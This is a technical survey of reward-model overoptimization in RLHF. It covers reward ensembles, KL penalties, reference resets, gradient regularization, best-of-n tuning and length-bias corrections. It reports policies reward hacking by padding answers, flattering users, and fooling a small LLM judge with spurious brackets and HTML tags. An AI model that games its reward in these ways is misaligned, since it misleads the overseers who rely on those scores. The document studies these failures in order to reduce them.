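Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale's zero is. The win rates are more modest. With noisy labels, the answer an ensemble selected beat a single model's choice on 58% of prompts, and the three rules were within a percentage point of each other. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate rose to 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

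The choice of rule made more difference in PPO. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, a policy trained on the mean won 51% of comparisons with policies trained on single models, which is roughly chance, while one trained with the variance penalty won 59%. This is evidently because a policy trained on the mean drifts towards answers like B. During training on noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its initial level under the mean, but rose only 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

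Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. When the researchers extended these runs from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the gold reward stayed close to its best level. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up significantly worse.

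Four or five models seem to be enough, since performance improved noticeably from three models to four but hardly at all from four to five. The weight λ wasn't critical, though 0.5 worked best in best-of-n. At β = 0.01, the 1/(2β) rule from Hahami and colleagues would give a weight of 50, which supports their caution that the two coefficients need not match.

A team can't use validation loss to pick a single robust reward model in place of an ensemble. In one set of five, optimizing against the model with the highest loss did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower losses did. To find the robust one, the team would have to train all five, optimize against each and judge the results, so it would still have to train the whole ensemble.

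### Why the two studies differ on KL

Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from a KL penalty beyond early stopping, while Coste and colleagues recommend combining one with an ensemble. Much of this difference probably arises because Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL, whereas Coste and colleagues mainly compared gold scores after a fixed number of steps. A penalty that stops the policy near its peak gold score gives a better final score than training past the peak, even if it never improves the score at any given KL.

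Their single-model runs fit the early-stopping account fairly well. A KL coefficient of 0.2 prevented the decline in true reward by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but this also meant the policy missed some of the gain. The ensemble changed the reward being optimized, so true reward followed a different curve. When that curve no longer falls steeply, the exact stopping point matters less and a small KL penalty is enough.

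Some of the difference may still come from the details of PPO, since neither study varied them much. The KL figures also aren't directly comparable, because Coste and colleagues estimate KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, which is accurate only when the policies are similar. For a whole answer with a log-ratio of 10 nats, the formula gives 50.

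The coefficient of 0.01 won't work for a pipeline whose rewards have a different spread, and even flipping labels changes the spread. If the better answer wins 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two answers is log 3, or about 1.1 points, whereas with perfectly consistent labels the gap can keep growing for as long as the reward model trains. Each team has to find its own coefficient, but it can use the same method of starting with a weak penalty and raising it until held-out quality stops declining.

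### Moving the reference model

With *reference resets*, the training code periodically replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy, so the policy can continue from its current state. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, which they scored with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They trained with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

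Resets improved greatly on a fixed reference for three of the four policies. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary rose from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter policy and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The strongest policy stayed at about 82%. Resets also gave a higher gold score than any fixed β at the same KL from the original policy. Early stopping can't do this because it only selects a point on the existing curve.

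Ackermann and colleagues found that neither smaller values of β nor a schedule that lowered β when the reward stopped rising could match resets, although in theory resets should be equivalent to a smaller β. Each full round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, so after i rounds the optimal policy is the one a single run would reach with β/i.

In their explanation, further training after the reward levelled off moved the policy to a region where the gradient was smaller and the proxy predicted the gold model's choices more accurately. Resetting there meant that the next round started with a more trustworthy reward. Training for a while after the reward stalls is therefore important, and the method takes many more gradient steps than an ordinary run.

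Under the formula, a bias that all reward models share grows with each round. In the earlier sycophancy example, five rounds at β = 1 would have the same effect as one at β = 0.2, which makes 98% of the answers sycophantic. If resets improve accuracy only where the reward model's errors are erratic, a steady preference for agreement will still compound.

Gao and colleagues analysed a more expensive kind of restart, in which developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. Under their law for reinforcement learning, dividing a distance d into k such rounds adds γ · d · log k to the gold reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and γ stay the same from round to round. The prediction can't hold for arbitrarily large k, since log k has no upper limit.

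### Penalizing steep rewards

If small gradients accompany accurate rewards, we can train for small gradients directly. Gradient regularization maximises the average reward minus a coefficient times the squared length of the policy's gradient. At each step, the code computes the gradient, moves the policy's weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients indicates the direction in which the gradient gets larger, and the code adjusts the update away from that direction.

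The argument for this is that two nearly identical answers should rarely differ much in true quality. If adding a few brackets raises the score sharply, the increase is probably an error, and a policy that has settled on such an answer would score much lower if the answer changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Text doesn't meet these conditions, so only the experiments support the method for language models.

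In one of these, the researchers used reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences to train policies on general instructions. They tuned each method's strength separately, stopped training early, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the results with reference answers.

| Method | Win rate, 0.5B policy | Win rate, 1.5B policy | Win rate, 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
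| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performed best at every size, though it led the KL penalty by less than two points at two of the three sizes. Resets no longer had the large advantage they showed on summarization. They were slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty at one size and worse at the other two, so that advantage evidently doesn't carry over to every task and judge. When the researchers repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline with different reward models, gradient regularization helped most where the reward model was weak, and resets did slightly better with the strongest one.

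This makes gradient regularization a reasonable experiment for a small team, but it is too new to be a default. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a broad, flat region in which the reward is consistently wrong. Length bias may well create such a region. If each additional sentence adds a little to the score, there is no sharp peak to avoid.

### Training without a KL term

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 training recipes for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 left it out, while the recipe for Kimi K2 kept it. The first two omitted it on tasks with automatically checked rewards, to let the policy move further from the base model. There is also less reason to stay close to the base model on such tasks, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution is equally accurate on familiar and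 unfamiliar text. Supporters of the penalty cite training stability.

The same researchers tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one condition a rule checked the answer and its format, and in the other a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge, given the correct solution, graded the answer. The percentages below are accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Policy | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
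|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller policy and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the LLM judge, removing it cut the larger policy's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies trained without regularization learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge was small, and a stronger one would presumably be harder to fool, but the difference is large enough that a team adopting a recipe without a KL term should check what kind of reward the recipe was for. If the reward comes from a learned model, training needs some other restraint.

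Automatic checks aren't completely safe either. When the researchers trained a policy without regularization on MATH, a harder set of problems, it concentrated on the easier problems, even though it was rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly.

### Choosing n in best-of-n

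In best-of-n the number of samples does the job of β, and tuning it requires no training. A team needs a set of prompts, a pool of N answers to each, and two scores for every answer: one from the reward model in use, and one from a judge that it trusts more. One pool is enough to estimate the result for every n up to N. Sort the answers by proxy score from lowest to highest, and let gᵢ be the trusted score of the answer in position i. The average trusted score under best-of-n is then

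R(n) = Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that answer i is the highest-ranked of n answers drawn at random from the pool. Suppose that a pool of four has trusted scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, in order of rising proxy score. The formula gives 0.45 for n = 1, 0.53 for n = 2, 0.45 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4. The best choice is n = 2, since larger values select the overrated top answer too often. A real calculation would average these curves over a few hundred prompts.

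Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turn this into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which looks for the n at which the curve's slope is zero. They support it with a theorem stating that the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, for any bounded and non-negative true reward. As stated, this is too strong. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its true reward is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. Under best-of-n the average true reward is

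n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

which rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at about n = 26, and then climbs towards 1. The single turn is guaranteed if the true reward itself turns only once as u rises, for example when a proxy is reliable except among its highest scores. That may be the usual case, but computing the whole curve from the pool avoids having to assume it.

To see how much the best n varies, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons with four random seeds, using the answers and gold scores that Coste and colleagues had published. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n increased. This happened more with noisy labels and with less training data. In other runs, the true reward declined from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which means not using the reward model at all. In a few, it stayed flat or fell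 and then rose at large n. A value of n taken from another team's paper is therefore unreliable.

The researchers also recommend a softer selection rule, which samples from the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. With a well-chosen temperature, it reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. All of these methods need scores from a trusted judge for calibration. The researchers suggest an LLM judge or a larger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every request. If that judge shares the bias of the smaller reward model used for selection, the choice of n will reflect that bias too.

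### What a simulated judge cannot show

In a simulation, a proxy reward model is wrong only where it disagrees with the gold model. If the gold model scores long or flattering answers higher, a proxy that learns to do the same counts as correct, and a policy that pads its answers or flatters the user will raise the gold reward and look like a success. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, because labels can differ from what people want and the setup captures only the difference between the reward model and the labels. Their results therefore concern overoptimization and provide very little evidence about length bias or sycophancy.

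In their riddle example, the answer selected at n = 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model, which sets the true reward in the simulation, scored this answer 0.55 and the shorter, better answer, "A sponge", 0.48.

The label noise in these experiments is also easier for ensembles to handle than human error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the mistakes didn't consistently favour any kind of answer, and reward models with different seeds could fit them differently. Human labellers also make systematic errors, such as favouring agreeable answers, which are harder for ensembles trained on human comparisons to correct.

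A higher gold score also doesn't mean that an answer is accurate. Coste and colleagues printed sample answers to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport was "a major hub", which is a clear case of overoptimization. The conservative ensembles avoided this, and their four answers were much more readable. All four named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, but they gave different distances from the city, which were 10.7 miles, 23.7 miles, 43 miles and about 70 miles east.

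## Ensembles trained on human preferences

In simulations with randomly flipped labels, combining conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization. Human labels are a harder test because people make systematic mistakes that every member of an ensemble can learn. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how different its members are.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

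Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by controlling where the differences between reward models came from. They pretrained T5, an open language model from Google, five times, each with a different random seed that set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters).

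There are two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. A *pretraining ensemble* combines models from five different pretraining runs. A *fine-tuning ensemble* combines models that share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, which is all most teams could afford to vary.

Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit post summaries and the other of replies from a helpful assistant. The third rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article, and its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text supports another.

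On held-out data from the same source, the 25 models were almost interchangeable, with accuracies that typically varied by about a percentage point or less. They differed much more in which answers they selected. Given 16 candidate summaries, two of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% of the time if they didn't. (Chance would be 6%.)

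The models also overrated their own selections. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run scored those selections at 2.63, and models from other runs at 2.35. A fine-tuning ensemble can therefore detect only about half as much overrating as a pretraining ensemble.

### Gains in best-of-n

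To judge the selected answers, Eisenstein and colleagues trained an 11-billion-class T5 reward model, T5-XXL, on the same data.

It compared each selection with an ordinary answer from the starting policy. The table gives the share of comparisons the selection won, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for assistant replies. The ensembles use the mean score.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
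|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies | 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles helped in every row. With the largest models, a pretraining ensemble cut the share of lost summary comparisons from 14.7% to 10%, and a fine-tuning ensemble cut it by a bit less than half as much.

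A single larger reward model often helped more than an ensemble of smaller ones. On summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of comparisons, while a fine-tuning ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models won 81.4%, despite having more parameters in total. On assistant replies, the two were about equal. These results are a reason for a team with a small reward model to try a larger one before training five small ones.

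The aggregation rule made little difference, and the plain mean usually performed best or close to it. The median and the minimum require the models' scores to share a zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues added 0.01 · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss. This term pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Any team that trains its own reward models can easily add it.

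The T5-XXL evaluator learned from the same data as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the reward data, to compare answers. It judged each pair eight times in each order, and the researchers took the majority verdict. PaLM-2-Large also preferred the ensembles' selections to those of single models on both human-comparison tasks. The advantage of different pretraining was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies.

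### Reinforcement learning with a weaker KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the benefit of an ensemble depended heavily on the KL coefficient. The next table shows the T5-XXL score of policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models.

| KL coefficient (β) | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
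| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.3 the policy barely changes, and the three kinds of reward give nearly the same result. The ensembles do better only when the penalty is weak enough for the policy to exploit a single model's errors. A team that adds an ensemble but keeps β high may therefore see no benefit. Ensembles also don't prevent overoptimization. At β = 0.025 (last row), the score of the fine-tuning ensemble's policy collapses, and even the pretraining ensemble's policy does worse than at β = 0.05.

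With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the T5-XXL scores for both kinds of ensemble kept rising as the penalty weakened to β = 0.01, the lowest value in the experiment. But win rates judged by PaLM-2 fell as policies moved further from their starting point. T5-XXL, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, had evidently missed some of the damage. Teams that tune β should use a judge that was not trained on their preference data.

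These results are less favourable than those Coste and colleagues obtained in simulation. On the factual-consistency task, ensembles helped only slightly. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because every reward model there rewarded the same simple strategy of writing very little.

### Lists, padding and missing numbers

The researchers then looked for habits the trained policies had acquired. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of answers were lists for the policy trained on a pretraining ensemble, and also for three policies each trained on a different one of its five members.

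Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have revealed a problem in the data. The reward models must have learned their preference for lists indirectly, perhaps from features that often accompany them.

On the Reddit task, the ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries, and the longest stretch of text that a summary shared with the original post also doubled. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, but training amplified the slight preference for length until the policy's summaries were far longer than either kind. On the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong but is less informative.

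In all these cases the pretraining ensemble failed in the same way as its members, even though it was the most diverse ensemble available.

### Why disagreement gives no warning

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among reward models should help if the models disagree about unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two answers are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce answers that far from the data.

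Suppose five reward models trained on short answers have learned to add about 0.4 points per extra 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points between models. For an answer with 1,000 extra words, the average bonus is 4 points and the standard deviation is 0.2. Both grow with length, but the average bonus grows twenty times as fast, so subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 3.8 points, or 95% of the policy's incentive to pad.

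Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found the same weakness in a much larger model. They trained five reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter open model, on four public preference datasets. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same on ordinary chat and on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text.

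On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, the five models' mean score was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a single model. Most of the gain came on safety and reasoning questions. On the hardest chat questions, accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing. The models seem to have made many of the same mistakes on those questions.

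### Adapters and heads on a shared model

Training five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from models that share most of their parameters. One option is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights W and learns a small correction BA, so that a layer uses W + BA. A and B are thin matrices with few parameters, and an ensemble can consist of one shared model and five such pairs per layer.

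Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. They stack the members' A matrices vertically and add a training term that favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) relative to the stack's overall size. For two members whose A matrices are single rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √2, or about 1.41, if they are at right angles. The added term pushes members to use different features of the input, but it doesn't guarantee that they will score an answer differently, because two features can carry the same bias.

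A single fully fine-tuned reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached 68.5% accuracy on human comparisons of assistant replies. An ensemble of five ordinary LoRA models reached 71.0%, and an ensemble of five diversified LoRA models reached 72.0%. Some of the 2.5-point gain from the single model to the ordinary ensemble may come from LoRA rather than ensembling, since the comparison has no single LoRA model. With a much smaller model on summaries, all three methods were within 0.3 points of each other.

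Diversity alone did not stop overoptimization. When Zhai and colleagues trained a summarization policy on the mean score of the diversified ensemble, the gold reward rose and then clearly fell. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the members' scores removed the decline. However, the data for this test had been relabelled by a gold reward model, so the members could not have learned a shared bias from human labels. On the human-labelled assistant task, the full method earned a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF, but the two differed in both the reward model and the penalty, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

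Putting several output layers, or heads, on one shared network takes even less compute. All the heads score answers from the same internal features, so if those features make a padded answer look thorough, every head starts from the same mistake. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, a multi-head model scored 81.4% on RewardBench, below the single model's 82.9%, and its uncertainty, like the full ensemble's, stayed flat on unfamiliar material. This was one implementation with its own training procedure, so the result doesn't rule out other multi-head designs, but it gives a small team little reason to start with one.

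### Averaging weights instead of scores

A prediction ensemble has to run every member on every answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging each weight across several reward models to produce a single model of the original size. It fine-tunes the reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the data, the learning rate, the dropout rate and the supervised checkpoint each one starts from. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model, but fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model stay close enough for it to work.

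Weight averaging can also be better than score averaging at filtering out quirks that only some training runs learn. In a simplified two-layer model where each run learns to use a certain feature with probability p, averaging many models' scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature is scaled by p in each layer. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.2 with score averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging. If every run learns to reward length, that feature has a weight of 1 with either method.

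Experiments with mislabelled data fit this account. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than a prediction ensemble and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

The study's best-known result is that a policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained with the best single one. Both the training labels and the verdicts came from PaLM-L, a language model. Any bias in PaLM-L's preferences would therefore count as quality, so the win rate is weaker evidence about human preferences than it appears. The study also provides little evidence on whether weight averaging beats a good prediction ensemble, because computing limits restricted the prediction ensembles to two members.

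Using ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not improve the best result. The researchers suspect that the four extra models were less accurate. As with the T5 ensembles, the method worked best with a lower KL coefficient than a single reward model needed.

WARM's members must share a pretraining run, so it can't use different pretraining runs, the most effective source of diversity in the T5 experiments. Averaging the members into one model also removes the disagreement that an ensemble could penalize. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each member relies mainly on summary length, the average will probably do so too. Still, a team that has already trained reward models at several learning rates can test their average with very little extra work.

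### Merging experts inside one model

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the variation inside a single training run. Fu and Xue copy some of the model's layers eight times to form a mixture of experts, an architecture in which a router sends each token to a few of the copies. One copy is always active and has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the other seven share the remaining 0.25. After training, they merge each layer's copies back into one ordinary layer by a weighted average, with weights tuned on 1,000 comparisons, so the finished reward model runs as fast as a conventional one.

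The seven experts probably do not become very different from one another, because they start as identical copies, learn from the same comparisons, and together contribute only a quarter of the merged layer. Fu and Xue did not measure how much the experts differ.

The main test used human preference data and TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Policies trained on the merged reward model reached a higher gold reward than those trained on a conventional one and kept more of it, although their gold reward still declined after its peak. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the policies' answers. The percentages are for the best version, in which the router activated six experts per token.

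| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one conventional reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Policy trained on the mean of four reward models | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained on the worst-case score of four | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Starting policy, without reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

The lead over a plain average of four models is small, and the version with four active experts lost to that average more often than it won. Even the best policy was only modestly better than the model it started from (last row). The average also seems to have been harder to beat than the worst-case rule, which agrees with the T5 results on human labels.

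These reward models were weak, so the comparison is of limited use to a team with a better one. On human comparisons of helpful replies, the conventional TinyLlama reward model was right only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the merged one was right 57.6% of the time. With a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, merging improved accuracy by just 1.4 points, from 65.8% to 67.2%. The largest base model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters.

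### A single model that reports its uncertainty

The alternative that Sun and colleagues propose has no members at all. Their reward model has two outputs for each answer, a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. Training replaces the usual Bradley-Terry probability with its average over the two answers' score distributions:

P(y₁ preferred) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂²

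If two answers' mean scores differ by 2 points with no uncertainty, the model predicts an 88% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. With a standard deviation of 2 for each answer, the probability drops to about 73%. Raising the standard deviation therefore reduces the loss when the labels contradict the model's ranking, and lowering it reduces the loss when they agree. This lets the model learn, without extra labels, where its comparisons are unreliable.

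In tests, this uncertainty was more informative than ensemble disagreement. It was higher on unfamiliar mathematics, law and foreign-language data than on ordinary chat. It rose as the researchers reversed more of the training labels, peaked when about half were reversed, and fell as the reversed preference became consistent. The model's RewardBench accuracy was 84.2%, close to the five-model average, with a fraction of the computation. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with a conventional reward model peaked at around step 600, while the policy trained with the new model improved for longer and reached a higher win rate.

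The penalty it uses has an odd property, however. Sun and colleagues don't subtract s directly. They measure how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers, and treat a large overlap as uncertainty:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²)))

If recent answers all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new answer with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 and gets the full penalty. An answer with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 has an overlap of only 0.54, so it gets about half the penalty, even though the penalty should catch suspiciously high and uncertain scores. The comparison set changes with the policy, which limits the problem if scores rise gradually. A team that tries this method should check which answers lose the most points.

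If labellers share a consistent bias, such as preferring longer answers, their labels don't conflict, and the model can learn to reward length with low estimated uncertainty (a small s). An answer on an unfamiliar subject is also easier to recognize as unusual than an answer on a familiar subject that is twice as long.

### The missing test for sycophancy

None of these studies measured whether an ensemble makes an assistant less sycophantic. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recommend that tests of reward-model fixes report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's answers. Some of the ensemble studies report length, but none report the other two.

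Shapira and colleagues found that each of their three reward models favoured agreement with the user on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As a rough estimate, if each model did so on 35% of prompts, independently of the others, a majority of the three would still favour agreement on 28%. If all three favoured agreement on the same prompts, the figure would stay at 35%. So even under the generous assumption of independence, a majority vote among three such models would reduce how often agreement is favoured by only about a fifth.

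A team doesn't need to train a policy to check whether an ensemble could reduce sycophancy. It needs a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, each with an agreeing answer and a correction, and scores for both answers from every reward model it has. An ensemble could help on prompts where only one or two models score the agreeing answer higher. Where all of them do, the team has to fix the labels or penalize sycophancy directly.

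Training ensemble members on different labels might also make them more diverse. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers, but did not test this. Prediction ensembles can also mix reward models built on different base models, which gives a small team some of the benefit of separate pretraining without its cost.

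## Training runs with length and hedging penalties

Ensembles don't remove a length bias that all their members share, so researchers have also tried correcting for length directly in the comparisons, the reward model, the reward formula and the DPO loss. Penalties for hedging work in a similar way but are supported by much less evidence, and with some reward models they would make an existing bias worse.

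### How much of the reward gain comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human comparisons of long answers), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

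They then sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where length is nearly constant. Gains within bins made up 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is probably higher because its answers started close to the length limit and couldn't grow much. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins, but a run with three times the KL coefficient, which kept answers shorter, still gave only 15%.

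Next they threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens (156 for WebGPT). The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting policy's, according to language models simulating human judges. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
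| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, the length reward added only 18 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples added 41 tokens and won 48%, so a preference for longer answers alone doesn't explain the judges' choices there. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive. Without the KL penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

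Newer models' answers still grow longer during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of chat prompts.

### Changing the comparisons

The length bias in the data was much milder than in the reward models. Always guessing that people preferred the longer answer was right 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced the stronger bias to how the reward models learned. The models gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs, and when they scored one much higher, rightly or wrongly, it was usually the longer one.

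One remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until longer answers win and lose equally often at each difference in length. The results were inconsistent. On Stack, the policy trained on balanced data wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed (0.62).

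Another change to the data worked better on average, although it doesn't use length. The researchers added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question, which teaches the reward model to take relevance into account. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. The resulting policies won 49% of comparisons against ordinary PPO on WebGPT (with answers 40% shorter), 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD. The change takes a few lines of code and no new labels, so it is a sensible first experiment for a team that trains its own reward model.

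### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest change to the reward itself is

adjusted reward = r − α · length

A team can estimate α by fitting a line to reward against length in a sample of scored answers and taking its slope. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and the correlation is 0.5, the slope is 0.5 · 2/100, or 0.01 points per token. This is an upper estimate of the bias, because some longer answers deserve their higher scores.

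Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, and their effect grows as β shrinks. The length penalty multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−α/β) for each extra token, so halving β doubles the penalty's effect on log-probability, unless the reward model's own length bonus cancels it.

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty scaled to the spread of rewards, adding (1 − length/N) · σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, training worked and cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 nearly halved the length on WebGPT, with a similarly low win rate of 45% against ordinary PPO.

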